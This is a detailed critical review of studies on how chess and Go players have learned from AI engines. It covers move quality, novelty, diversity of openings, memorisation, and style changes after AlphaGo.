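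Riedl and Bogert also conclude that access to AI widens the skill gap. For each analysed game, the stronger half of players gained 0.037 points of accuracy and the weaker half 0.021. But these figures are not corrected for motivation. If the analysis has no effect of its own, it cannot have widened the gap, and the stronger players would have pulled ahead with books and puzzles too. Riedl and Bogert accept that this remains an open question. They do show that free access did not narrow the gap, since the players with the most to learn used it least and less productively.

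They used a different method to study variety. They measured how evenly players on Lichess spread their games over the standard catalogue of openings, and compared the 15 days before and after each of 42 updates to the site between 2020 and 2023. The release notes for 24 of these updates mentioned "analysis". After those updates, diversity of play fell by 0.14 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical size of its day-to-day variation). With 30 days on either side, it fell by 0.27. Diversity changed little around randomly chosen dates without an update.

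This is at best suggestive evidence that engine feedback makes openings more uniform, though Riedl and Bogert call it causal. A word in the release notes doesn't show that more people analysed their games after the update, and the 15-day result is barely statistically significant. Diversity also rose by 0.19 standard deviations after the unrelated updates, a larger change than the fall they attribute to AI. They think the site's puzzles and training tools may have broadened people's play, but they did not test this.

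A more direct sign of narrowing is that the more games individual players had analysed, the more likely they were to repeat an opening from their previous five games. This was more pronounced among stronger players. Engine analysis may lead people towards the same few lines, or serious players may both analyse their games and stick to a repertoire, as coaches have long told them to.

### Help on demand and help rationed by the system

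Lichess players see the engine's evaluation after the game, when they have already chosen their own moves. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani ran an experiment on help during the game. They recruited 216 chess club members who had trained for at least a year, about half of them 18 or younger. Participants received $10, with bonuses of up to $150, according to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*.

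*AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes an app that the students used for 12 weeks alongside their normal coaching. They played against an engine set to their level. When a position contained an important opportunity, the app alerted them that there was a best move but did not reveal it. After the student moved, the app either confirmed the choice or showed the missed move and explained why it mattered. One group, picked at random, also had a button that revealed the best move at any time, along with the idea behind it and a likely continuation.

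By the end, students with only rationed engine help had improved their performance by 64%, while those who could also get help by pressing a button had improved by 30%, according to Poulidis's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* in INSEAD Knowledge. The button group did better at first in the training games, when the engine was finding some of their moves, but the other group eventually caught up. The button group did worse in tests without help. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that follow-up tests some weeks later still showed a difference.

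Asking for help hurt students' learning when the positions were hard but within their reach. It made little difference when the positions were trivial or far beyond them. A student who spends four minutes on a position within reach, rejects two moves and picks a third can use the correct move to fix their reasoning, whereas a student who asks for help immediately sees the same move before doing any reasoning.

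Students in the button group also played 24% fewer training games, and many told the researchers that using the button made success feel less like their own. Less practice can explain only part of the 34-percentage-point gap between the groups. Under the crude assumption that learning is proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would reduce the gain from 64% to about 49%. That would leave 19 percentage points for other causes, such as the skipped effort within each game.

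Students were aware of the problem, and one told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Yet requests for tips rose from about five a game in the first week to 11 in the last, or one every three or four moves. When asked which kind of training they would want in future, 40% of the button group chose no tips at all, the most popular answer. Glessmer interprets this as a wish to avoid the temptation.

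Stronger players were no better than weaker ones at resisting the button. It reduced learning less among students who had spent more hours a week on chess before the experiment, but they still learned less than similar students without it. This qualifies the Lichess finding that stronger players made better use of the engine. Strong players seem to have more of the curiosity needed to review a painful defeat, but skill at chess doesn't give them the restraint to avoid looking at the answer during a difficult game.

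Random assignment makes this the strongest evidence on how people should use an engine. But every student in the experiment received alerts, so it shows that adding the button did harm, but not whether the alerts helped. Club members who stayed out of the programme improved less than either group, which suggests that the training as a whole was useful, but they had not volunteered and may have been less keen. The alerts also told students when a position was critical, which players in a tournament have to notice for themselves.

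### Teaching grandmasters something new

Club players can learn from an engine what a good coach already knows, but it is a separate question whether the world's best players can learn something no coach knows. AlphaZero taught itself chess from the rules, so it may have picked up ideas that people never had, but it stores them as numbers in a neural network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract some of these ideas and teach them to four top grandmasters.

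They first looked for a concept inside the network. When AlphaZero processes a position, each layer of the network turns it into a long list of numbers, z. A concept is a second list of numbers, v, that acts as a direction. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a score, v·z, for how strongly the concept is present in the position. For example, one direction might give higher scores as a king becomes more exposed.

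To find directions that matter for AlphaZero's decisions, Schut and colleagues used its search. In a given position the program considers several continuations and settles on one. They compared the chosen line with a rejected one and looked for a direction v such that

v·z(chosen line, step t) ≥ v·z(rejected line, step t)

at every step t. A direction that meets this condition represents something that AlphaZero's preferred play has more of. Very many directions can do so, so they favoured one that uses as few of the network's numbers as possible.

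Most of what this turns up will be useless to a student, either because people already know it or it is a quirk of the network. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept was teachable. They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that did not yet find the relevant moves and trained it to copy the stronger version's preferences in positions where the concept was prominent. They then tested it on other positions with the same concept. If it didn't improve on those, they dropped the concept.

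To test whether a concept was new, the researchers fed the network one set of positions from human games and another from AlphaZero's games, and found the main directions in which its internal numbers varied for each set. They then tried to rebuild the concept by combining directions from one set at a time. They counted the concept as new if the directions from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more closely than the same number of directions from human games. A concept that passes this test is rare in human play, but someone may still have thought of it.

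The grandmasters first tried to solve a set of positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions and tried to solve new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better after studying.

The result is weak evidence that studying AlphaZero's moves helped, because there were only four players and no control group. If studying made no difference and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would still improve in one case out of 16. Their chances of improving were probably better than even, because by the second round they had warmed up and knew that the answer was likely to be a move they would normally dismiss. A comparison group that solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's moves in between would have shown how much these advantages contributed. A better score on selected positions also does not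 establish that a player will recognise the idea in a real game, where no one has selected the position.

Still, the experiment makes it plausible that people can learn some of the knowledge in a superhuman program. The grandmasters were among the few people able to extract an idea from a handful of unexplained moves, and the researchers had worked hard to choose which moves to show them. They also had the grandmasters attempt each position before seeing the answer, the order that worked better for the club players.

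### Explanations in words, and Markoš's complaint

Less expert players often can't tell why an engine prefers a move. A line such as "knight to d2, +0.6" shows the preferred move and its evaluation, but not what to look for in future games. *From Game Records to Training Action*, a small interview study of ten college players, found that the players needed coaches, teammates, books and their own experience to turn the engine's lines into something they could practise.

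An engine that explained its moves in words might fill this gap, but the Poulidis experiment gives a reason to doubt that explanations are enough. Students who could press the button to see a move and the idea behind it learned less than students who read explanations of missed moves only after committing to a move of their own. The experiment didn't compare explained moves with unexplained ones, so explanations may well have helped both groups, but they did not make up for the effort that students skipped when they asked too early.

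In 2026, the Slovak grandmaster Ján Markoš wrote in *Šachům vládnou stroje už dávno* ("Machines have long ruled chess") that chess players hardly try to work out answers for themselves any more. But he also thinks they can show other people how to work with AI.

Taken literally, the complaint can't be true of tournaments, where players still have to find their moves alone once their preparation runs out. It also doesn't describe most of the people Riedl and Bogert followed on Lichess, who never consulted the engine. It is more believable about serious players studying at home, because professionals preparing an opening usually start from the engine's suggestions. It also fits the students who pressed the button 11 times a game.

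If the habit were damaging professionals' own judgement, their moves should be getting worse in positions they haven't prepared. The accuracy figures that Bilalić and colleagues collected can't show whether this is happening, because they end in 2021 and mix memorised moves with moves worked out during the game. Shuffled chess would be a better test, since players have to think from the first move.

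## Go: whether professionals play better since AlphaGo

Professional Go players choose clearly better opening moves than they did before 2016, when the quality of their openings had hardly changed for decades. There is much less evidence that they play the rest of the game better. The difference matters for judging what they learned, because players can memorise parts of an opening at home but have to work out most later moves at the board.

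### Grading seventy years of openings

The longest record comes from Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go engine, to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game, counting both players' moves.

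For each position, KataGo chose its own best move and estimated the win rate after that move and after the one the person played. The Decision Quality Index is

DQI = 100 − (win rate after the engine's move − win rate after the human move).

Suppose the engine's move would give Black a win rate of 54%, and Black plays a move that gives 51%. Black has given up 3 percentage points, so the move scores 97. A blunder that left Black with 34% would score 80, and the engine's move would score 100. Because the index compares two moves from the same position, a player who is losing badly can still score 100.

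The index seems to track good play. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) used nearly the same measure and found that winners gave up an average of 3.43 points per move and losers 3.88. It also examined a 13-year-old professional who secretly used an engine in an online tournament game in September 2020 and later confessed. In that game she gave up 1.02 points per move over her first 50 moves, compared with 2.35 in her other 51 professional games.

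After adjusting for differences between players, Shin and colleagues found that decision quality hardly changed from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. They had expected more progress in the early decades. In chess, by contrast, Strittmatter and colleagues found that successive generations improved long before strong home engines existed. One possible reason for the difference is that a slightly poor opening move in Go may not do visible harm until a hundred moves later, so players couldn't easily tell from their results which popular openings were mistakes.

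The cause is easier to identify in Go than in chess because the quality of professional play had been flat for a long time before it improved. Neither the internet nor the pandemic explains the timing well, since the internet had been available to Go players for many years by 2016 and the pandemic began when the improvement was already under way.

### New moves caught up with familiar ones

Shin and colleagues also scored each game's novelty as 60 minus the number of the first move that made it differ from every earlier game in their database. A game that first differs at move 10 scores 50, and earlier departures score higher. Scores tend to fall over time because the database grows, giving each new game more earlier ones to match, but scores rose sharply after superhuman engines arrived.

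Shin and colleagues then asked whether the new moves were any good. They fitted an equation of the form

DQI = 0.598 × After − 0.608 × New + 0.515 × (After × New) + adjustments,

where "After" is 1 for moves played since superhuman engines arrived and 0 for earlier ones, and "New" is 1 for the move that first takes a game out of the record. The adjustments allow for who played the move and how far into the game it came. Setting the familiar moves of the earlier period to zero gives these averages:

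| | Before superhuman engines | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.598 | +0.598 |
| New moves | −0.608 | +0.505 | +1.113 |
| New moves compared with others | −0.608 | −0.093 | +0.515 |

Before engines, new moves gave up about 0.61 percentage points more than comparable familiar moves. Afterwards, new moves were still worse, but by only about 0.09 points, because they had improved almost twice as much as other moves.

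These numbers do not show that novelty caused much of the improvement, although the study's title suggests it did. Each game has only one move that first takes it out of the record, or about one in 60 of the moves studied. The extra improvement of 0.515 points on that move raises the average over all 60 by less than 0.01 points, while the general improvement was about 0.6. Novelty could still matter indirectly, if a new move leads to positions that people handle better, but the equation doesn't test that. It also doesn't account for the possibility that moves at some stages of the opening improved more than others, whether they were new or not. More than half of the new moves came before move 10, so they may have improved more partly because they were played early. Shin and colleagues leave open whether engines improved decisions by increasing novelty.

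Although novelty rose, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, report that diversity of play fell.

### Understanding or memorisation

Players could have produced both the better and the newer moves by copying an engine without understanding it. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* (2026) reports that professionals train daily by replicating KataGo's suggestions and that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, matches the engine's choice over 37% of the time. That figure alone is poor evidence of copying, because professionals matched KataGo's first choice on about 40% of the first 60 moves in games since 1950, and most of those games took place before the engine existed.

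Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether players had simply memorised whole sequences of moves. If they had, their play should have improved only while those sequences lasted. By move 21, 99% of games no longer matched any other sequence in the database, yet decision quality also rose in moves 21 to 50.

A competitive Go player rejects this reasoning in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a blog post from September 2025. Go players memorise joseki, standard sequences of moves in one corner, rather than whole boards, and early in the game the corners barely affect one another. The blogger describes a practice game in which, by move 7, the position no longer matched any in a database of 80,000 games. Yet by move 36, both players had still played only moves they had memorised for that part of the board.

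If players knew only 30 sequences for a corner, they could combine them across the four corners in about 810,000 (30^4) ways. Most of those boards would be new to the database, even though every part of them was familiar. The objection therefore seriously weakens the test.

The best reply is that players also improved at moves that came after many of the joseki had probably ended. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) say in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* that players depart from standard sequences after about move 30. If so, memorised corner sequences can't easily explain better play in moves 31 to 50. But the blogger estimates making no more than five to ten real decisions before move 60 in a typical tournament game. Neither side has measured how many of these moves players know by heart. Even a player who has memorised every corner sequence must choose one that suits the rest of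 the board, and players may have learned from engines to choose better.

In another test, Shin and colleagues left out every move that matched KataGo's first choice. The remaining 60% of moves still improved, so players did more than copy KataGo's top move. But the test doesn't show that they worked out the alternatives for themselves. The blogger points out that early in the game more than ten moves are often about equally good, and that strong players know many of them. Someone could memorise the engine's third choice. Players may also have studied with a different engine whose first choice KataGo ranks second.

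Players' replies had also improved when an opponent first departed from the engine's best line, but this test has the same problem. If the opponent chose another well-known move, the player may have memorised the reply.

Shin and colleagues also checked whether players had copied their new openings from games that engines played against themselves. They generated 600,000 moves of engine play, added them to the database as if they dated from just before superhuman engines arrived, and calculated novelty again. Human games that followed these sequences would now count as less novel, but the rise in novelty hardly changed. New moves that differed from KataGo's first choice also came earlier in the game than before. These results make it unlikely that players were repeating long engine openings move for move, but players could still have combined memorised corner sequences in new ways.

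Shin and colleagues conclude that memorisation can't be the sole explanation, and their evidence makes this modest claim plausible. The blogger suspects that experts typically get only superficial memorisation from engines. The evidence doesn't establish either claim. A player who has replaced a bad corner sequence with a better one has learned something useful, even if they can't explain why it is better.

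### Little sign of improvement later in the game

The blogger's most damaging objection is that professionals seem to have improved only in the opening. A full game lasts over 200 moves, and the blogger considers those after move 60 more important. The 2023 study covered only the first 60 moves, so its results can't be used to test this objection.

An earlier study looked further into the game. In *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2021) examined 1.3 million moves made by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. They found improvement in each player's first 50 moves but no visible improvement in moves 51 to 140. They numbered each player's moves separately, so the first 50 extend to about move 100 of the game. By that count, the blogger puts the end of the improvement too early.

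The later study doesn't quite match this. It numbered both players' moves together and reported improvement in moves 21 to 50, but not in moves 51 to 60. It stopped at move 60, citing the earlier work as the reason. The improvement may have ended near move 50 or near move 100, but neither study found any in the second half of the game. Games in the Korean data averaged 216 moves.

A separate team found the same concentration in the opening. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, graded professional games from 2015 to 2019 with another superhuman engine, Leela Zero. Players under 27 improved more than older ones, by 0.203 percentage points per move over the first 30 moves. Over the first 180 moves, this extra gain averaged only 0.050. If those averages apply to the same games, the extra gain over moves 31 to 180 was

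(180 × 0.050 − 30 × 0.203) / 150 ≈ 0.02 points per move,

about a tenth of the gain in the opening. The calculation covers only the difference between age groups, so it doesn't exclude a later improvement that both shared.

In their 2021 version, Choi and colleagues suggest two reasons why engines help most in the opening. The first is that someone who plays 100 practice games against an engine may meet similar opening positions in all of them, but a particular middle-game position only once. This fits the memorisation account, though repetition can also help people learn principles. The second reason is that players have the most possible moves to choose from in the opening and are least able to calculate the consequences.

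### How much the better openings are worth

Mistakes of different sizes can lower a player's win rate by the same amount. Go players win by controlling more of the board, and White receives extra points, called komi, because Black moves first. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* gives an example from the blogger's home computer. On an empty board, the engine gives White a 60% chance of winning with a komi of 7.5 points and 44% with 6.5, so one point changes the win rate by 16 percentage points. Once a player's win rate is down to 10%, even a mistake worth many points can't lower it by more than 10 percentage points.

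The index therefore exaggerates opening mistakes compared with late ones. The blogger accepts that it can still fairly compare moves at the same stage of the game. Both teams used it that way to track improvement, so the flaw doesn't account for the better openings.

It could, however, hide some improvement later in the game. If both players now make fewer opening mistakes, more games may be close at move 100, where a one-point error lowers a player's win rate more than it would in a one-sided game. Players could then lose fewer points in the middle of the game while their mistakes still lowered their win rate by as much as before. A study that measured lost points instead of win rate would be a better test.

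Choi and colleagues found that professionals used to give up 2.47 percentage points per move in the first 30 moves, and on average 0.756 percentage points less after a superhuman engine became publicly available. Each player makes 15 of those moves, so the gain is about 11 percentage points per game. At the blogger's rate of 16 percentage points to one point on the board, the better openings are worth about 0.7 points of territory.

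That advantage matters among top players, since a game can be won by half a point, but it wouldn't let an ordinary professional of 2019 beat the champions of 2015. An engine's win rate is based on very strong play by both sides from then on. People make further mistakes that can easily outweigh a lead of less than one point, so an 11-percentage-point gain in the engine's estimated win rate would mean a smaller gain in actual wins.

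Choi and colleagues also found 33.7% fewer errors, which they define as moves where the player's win rate fell by at least 10 percentage points from the player's previous move. The largest drop in a game shrank by 21.9%. These results also probably describe mainly the opening rather than the whole game, because the main dataset has 749,190 moves from 24,973 games, exactly 30 per game.

### Watching AlphaGo and using an engine

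Professionals could watch a superhuman program well before they could use one. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. DeepMind published 50 of its games against itself in May 2017, but never released the program. Players discussed its strange moves and had to guess their purpose.

Leela Zero, a free program built on AlphaGo's published methods, came out in October 2017. Together with study software such as Lizzie, it let a player enter any position and see several candidate moves, a win rate for each and the likely continuation. A player who doubted a suggested move could try another and see the engine's reply.

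Shin and colleagues found that Korean professionals' moves barely improved in the 19 months between AlphaGo's match and the release of Leela Zero, and improved markedly afterwards. They conclude that people learned from the engine's reasoning and not from its moves alone. But the open programs also gave players unlimited material, including analysis of their own games, whereas only 50 AlphaGo self-play games had been published. The candidate moves and win rates that the programs show also don't fully explain a decision. The findings support giving players an engine they can query, but can't show that seeing its reasoning caused the improvement.

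Shin and colleagues used South Korea's compulsory military service to separate the effect of engines from a general improvement. Most men serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. Professionals in the army could play in a tournament at most once a month, and had neither the time nor the powerful computer needed to study with an engine. Their moves showed no lasting improvement, unlike those of players outside the army.

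The 2020 version of the work reports that, between AlphaGo's match and the release of open programs, players outside the army reduced their average loss per move by 0.076 percentage points more than players who were serving. After the release, the difference was 0.278 points. This second difference is statistically significant, which is fairly good evidence that access to engines helped. The first isn't significant, but its 95% margin of error is about 0.26 points in either direction, so its range includes 0.278. The comparison therefore can't rule out that AlphaGo's games also helped.

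Military service itself could also have worsened players' decisions. Shin and colleagues checked this with players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo's match, and found no significant effect. The margin of error was about 0.18 points in either direction, so service could still have had a moderate effect.

The two teams date the turning point differently. Choi and colleagues start from February 2017, when an older program called Leela adopted a method like AlphaGo's, eight months before Leela Zero appeared. They estimate an improvement of only 0.222 percentage points in the first quarter after the update, rising later to as much as 1.3. This gradual rise is compatible with the Korean results, since the early gains would have been hard to see. It is also more consistent with learning over months of study than with a sudden change in fashion after one famous match.

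Practice against a weaker program doesn't seem to have been enough to improve professionals' play. Crazy Stone, released in 2015, was rated about 1,800 Elo points below the best human players, and Choi and colleagues found no improvement among professionals after its release. This agrees with Gaessler and Piezunka's finding that early chess computers helped players who were weaker than the machines.

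### Which professionals gained most

Choi and colleagues found that younger professionals improved the most. They compared players who were under 27 in February 2017 with older ones. Move quality had followed similar trends in both groups before the engine's release, but afterwards the younger group improved by an extra 0.203 to 0.268 percentage points per move, depending on the adjustments. When they used three age groups instead, the youngest improved by 0.338 points more than the oldest, and the middle group by 0.248 more than the oldest.

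These figures probably understate the effect of using an engine, because many older players used one too. Choi and colleagues had no records of which players studied with an engine, so they used age as a proxy. They suggest that younger professionals trust algorithms more and find new technology easier to use. Younger players might also memorise new sequences faster or have more time to study, and the data can't separate these effects from a greater willingness to use engines.

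The younger group's share of moves matching Leela Zero's first suggestion also rose by 3.1 percentage points more than the older group's. For moves among the engine's top five suggestions, the difference was 1.8 points. Choi and colleagues interpret the larger rise in exact matches as a sign that players learned from the engine. This is convincing, but one would also expect the same pattern if players had memorised the engine's first suggestions.

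Younger professionals' success rate against older opponents rose from 53.1% in 2015–2016 to 58.5% in 2017–2019. Some of that increase might have happened anyway, since over five years young players gain experience and some older ones pass their peak. After adjustments, Choi and colleagues estimate the younger players' gain at 2.4 percentage points and attribute about a fifth of it to better average move quality in the opening.

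Professionals at all levels improved, and the weaker ones improved slightly more. The top tenth reduced their average loss by up to 44.8%, and the bottom fifth by up to 49.3%. This differs from the Lichess study, in which stronger players used engine feedback more productively. Nearly all professionals have the skill and motivation to study seriously, so a free engine may mostly have given the weaker ones the expert advice they lacked. Shin and colleagues note that before engines, high-ranked players had an advantage because they could discuss the latest strategies with one another.

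Choi and colleagues also found that Chinese and South Korean professionals improved more than Japanese professionals, by 0.230 to 0.315 percentage points per move, although all three groups had played openings of similar quality before. AlphaGo played its famous matches in South Korea and China, and engines seem to have caught on more slowly in Japan. An expert the researchers interviewed said one reason was that people in Japan regard Go as an art form.

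## Go: whether play became more varied or more alike

Go professionals now depart from previously recorded games earlier than they did before 2016, but they use far fewer different sequences in the corners, where most games begin.

Suppose professionals play ten games in a year, two in each of five old openings. These openings have long histories, so each game repeats earlier ones until about move 20. The next year, an engine recommends a new opening that begins at move 6, and eight of the ten games use it. The first of these diverges from all earlier games at move 6. The other seven have few earlier games to follow, so they diverge at, say, move 10. The remaining two games use old openings and still diverge at about move 20. The average game now diverges at about move 12 instead of move 20, so novelty by this measure has risen even though most games now use the same opening.

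Researchers often express diversity as an effective number of openings. If a share pᵢ of the games uses opening i, the effective number is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Suppose players use five openings equally often in the first year, so the effective number of openings is 5. If the shares in the second year are 80%, 10% and 10%, the effective number falls to 1.9. Players still use three openings, but play is only about as varied as if they split their games evenly between two. The rise in novelty that Shin and colleagues measured after 2016 therefore doesn't show that Go became more varied.

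### Four centuries of first moves

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) provides the longest record of diversity, covering 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. It focuses on the first two moves, one by each player. If rotated and mirrored boards count as the same, there are 16,902 ways to play these moves, but only 256 occur in the database, and eight of them account for 90% of the games. The effective number of these two-move openings, a measure of their diversity, is 11.1 over the whole period.

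The first two moves of a game indicate how it will develop. When Beheim compared the first 50 moves of 6,000 games, those that began with the same two moves tended to resemble one another. Because there were many more games from recent decades, he measured diversity in random samples of 100 games from each period.

Japanese players used a few openings for hundreds of years, until young professionals such as Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen began trying radically different ones in the early 1930s. In one period before 1945, the effective number of openings reached 25.7. Most of these new openings disappeared after the Second World War. Komi, the extra points given to White, became standard at about the same time. It changed how aggressively each side needed to play, so players may have dropped some openings because of the new rule.

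Diversity recovered in the 1970s and early 1980s. Around 1985, many players switched to an opening in which both sides start on a 4-4 point (four lines from each edge) in neighbouring corners, and it displaced many rarer openings. Diversity reached low points in 1996 and 2012. It rose moderately when superhuman engines arrived a few years later.

Beheim also measured how much the mix of openings changed from one period to the next. The rate of change spiked in 2018 and then returned to its pre-AlphaGo level, and he concludes that AI caused only a modest, short-lived disruption. But the rate would also have fallen if players had kept every new opening and then switched less quickly, so the fall alone doesn't show that AI's effect wore off. The main families of openings are still the ones people established in the twentieth century, which is better support for his conclusion.

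Engines that learned Go without human games largely prefer the same families of openings as professionals, so professionals had little reason to change their first two moves. But Beheim found changes within the first seven moves. Many new continuations of the opening on two 4-4 points appeared after the internet arrived, and many of them disappeared after 2016.

### Why openings narrowed before engines

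Beheim suggests that openings became less varied partly because players became better connected. Strong players usually review a game together after it ends, so ideas spread through matches. He linked players who had met in a recorded game and used an algorithm to sort them into communities whose members mostly played one another. After the war, openings were most varied when there were many small communities, and became less varied as players merged into a few large ones. Variety peaked in the early 1980s, when there were about half as many players as now.

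Players in a small, separate community can keep developing an opening that others have abandoned, while in a large community a strong new idea or a damaging criticism soon reaches everyone. A respected person could therefore make play more uniform, much as an engine might today. In 1996 Go Seigen, by then one of the most admired players of the century, criticised a particular eighth move that had been gaining popularity and had a respectable win rate, and the move soon vanished from professional play.

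The evidence for this explanation is a correlation over time. The internet and digital collections of games spread while the communities were merging, and either could have made openings more alike without any change in who played whom. The database also covers more players in later decades, which could make communities look larger. But engines can't have caused a decline that began some thirty years before AlphaGo. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review of research on creativity among people and machines, cites this history as a reason to separate the effect of AI from the effect of the channels through which people receive it.

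### Corner sequences

The evidence that engines made play more uniform is much stronger for joseki, the standard sequences in one corner. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi and colleagues examined 69,996 professional games from 2003 to 2021, with about 15 million moves by 1,714 players. They recorded the first eight alternating moves in the corner where fighting began. Only 52,507 of the games contained such a sequence.

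For about 15 years, the four most common sequences in each year made up 8–13% of those played. Soon after engines became publicly available in 2017, the share of the top four reached 37%. The most popular sequence of the later period had almost never appeared before, but it soon accounted for 18.7% of the total. The five most popular sequences of the earlier period quickly fell out of use.

Choi and colleagues also calculated the probability that two sequences picked at random are the same, by adding up the squares of all the sequences' shares. It rose from about one in 200 to one in 20. Variety fell as much as if professionals had gone from using 200 sequences equally often to using 20 equally often.

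There was no comparison group without engines, but the timing makes other explanations difficult. The internet and the merging of player communities don't easily explain why concentration stayed low for so long and then tripled just as engines became available, though they may have helped the engines' suggestions spread quickly. In chess, similarly, Riedl and Bogert found that Lichess players who had used more engine analysis were spread over fewer openings.

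The result is compatible with Beheim's, because professionals can place their first stones much as they did in 2015 and then play different sequences around them. After 2016, diversity rose slightly in the first two moves and fell steeply in the corners. Either measure alone would give the wrong impression of the opening as a whole.

Professionals reconsidered moves such as the early 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters an opponent's corner by placing a stone on the third line from both nearby edges. The Asia Business Daily's *Go's 'SamSam'* reports that beginners readily played it but professionals regarded it as petty and would not have considered it early in a game. The invader gains territory in the corner, but the opponent gets strong stones facing the rest of the board. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) explains that AlphaGo left out several exchanges from the textbook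 sequence, so the invader gave away less. By April 2017, at least one professional had tried this version in an official game.

Early on, such moves seemed likely to make Go more varied. Baker and Fan quote former world champion Zhou Ruiyang as saying that "no move is impossible to play anymore" and that everyone was trying out new styles. But once players could check every idea with an engine, they could also see which ones it rated highest.

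The strongest professionals converged the most. Among players in the top tenth of the rankings, the ten leading sequences of 2021 made up 66.8% of those played that year, up from 4.02% in 2003. In the bottom tenth, the share of these sequences rose from 2.48% to 52.6%. Choi and colleagues suggest that top players understand an engine's unexplained moves better and know how to continue after them. Top players may also spend more time preparing.

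Choi and colleagues describe the new sequences as knowledge that AI helped players create. But how often people play a sequence shows who adopted it, not who invented it, and an engine may have supplied all eight moves. Weaker professionals also improved slightly more than the players who adopted the new sequences most.

### Tension in the middle of the game

These studies concern the opening, but in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in style over the first 200 moves. They measured strategic tension, meaning how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depend on one another. When tension is low, a player can treat each fight separately, but when it is high, a stone that saves one group may endanger another across the board.

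To calculate tension, Cerioli and colleagues divide the board into groups of connected stones and contested zones of empty points. KataGo predicts who will end up owning each point. They then add a stone at a random empty point, have KataGo predict again, and record how much the expected ownership of each area shifts. After repeating this with other random stones, they give the link between areas i and j the weight

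w = e^(−d/L) × |average of ΔᵢΔⱼ| × √(EᵢEⱼ)/19.

d is the distance between the areas, and L is a typical range that shrinks as the board fills. Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the shifts in ownership, so their product is large when the same stone affects both areas. The E terms adjust for the size of a zone and the number of empty points next to a group.

Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of all these weights. It is roughly the factor by which a disturbance grows each time it passes along the links. Two areas joined by a link of weight w have a tension of w. Three areas, each linked to the other two with weight w, have a tension of 2w, because each receives disturbances from the other two.

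Measuring tension differs from measuring who is ahead. In the second game between Lee Sedol and AlphaGo, AlphaGo's chances jumped most at move 50, but tension peaked at move 75, when the program was already well on its way to winning.

Cerioli and colleagues calculated tension for professional games from 1980 to 2026, using about 150 games for each four-year period, or roughly 1,800 in all. Tension was fairly stable until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its level in the 1980s and 1990s. Since 2016, the tension of professional games has been close to that of games Leela Zero plays against itself.

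The early start of the rise weakens the claim that professionals learned to play this way from AI. Cerioli and colleagues note that the rise coincided with early versions of Crazy Stone and similar programs, but professionals probably didn't learn it from them, since even the 2015 version of Crazy Stone brought no improvement in professionals' openings. Something else probably started the rise, and superhuman engines may have added to it.

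To measure how much engines added to the rise in tension, researchers would need to compare tension after 2016 with what the existing trend predicted. The straight line that Cerioli and colleagues fitted to all 47 years shows a significant increase but doesn't test for a change in 2016. Grouping the games into four-year periods also leaves only two data points between the start of the rise and AlphaGo's match, too few to establish a trend. The games come from both international tournaments and Japanese title matches, so a change in the mix could also have affected the average.

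Cerioli and colleagues argue that general improvement can't explain the rise in tension, because tension falls as amateurs get stronger. This is only partly convincing. Beginners' games have high tension because beginners fight at close range and capture many stones, a style that Cerioli and colleagues themselves distinguish from the coordinated play of experts, so the decline among amateurs doesn't show what happens when an expert improves.

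Tension doesn't measure novelty or diversity either, since every professional could have adopted the same complicated style. The tension results do suggest that human play has changed after the opening, even though studies of move quality found little improvement there. Professionals may now handle complex positions better but also enter them more often, which would explain why they make as many mistakes as before. In balanced games, their error rate still climbs through the late middle game, while the engines' seems to stay low.

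### Copying the engine

Michelle Kim's *AI Is Rewiring How the World's Best Go Players Think* (MIT Technology Review, 2026) reports that professional players try to copy an engine's moves as closely as they can instead of inventing their own. Digital Watch reported the same year that many players and fans find the resulting openings repetitive.

The complaint that play has become less varied is largely true of corner sequences. It isn't true of the whole board, because professionals combine familiar corners in different ways and their games diverge further in the later fights.

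Shin Jin-seo matched the engine's moves 37.5% of the time in a 2022 Korean league study, compared with 28.5% for the average professional, according to Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*. A match rate measures how similar a player's moves are to an engine's, not how novel they are or how much players resemble one another. Shin's higher rate doesn't prove that he copies the engine, because a stronger player will find more of its moves unaided.

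*PGD* (2022), a study of a large collection of professional games, found that after 2016 professionals' moves matched the engines' far more often in the first 50 moves, but the rise was much smaller later in the game. Better judgement would also produce more matches, but a rise concentrated in the opening is what one would expect if players memorised moves at home. Choi and colleagues found that professionals now spend less time on the standard corner sequences and more on later moves, which they can't prepare. This also suggests memorisation.

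Shin Jin-seo believes that studying with KataGo played a large part in his rise to world number one around 2020. In July 2026 he won a three-game match against the program, starting each game with two extra stones on the board. Afterwards he said that copying AI moves had led him into heavy fighting and "frequent, easy losses", and that playing in his own style was far more important. A player with such a head start does well to avoid complications, so his advice may not apply to even games between people.

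## Go: motivation, teaching and the number of players

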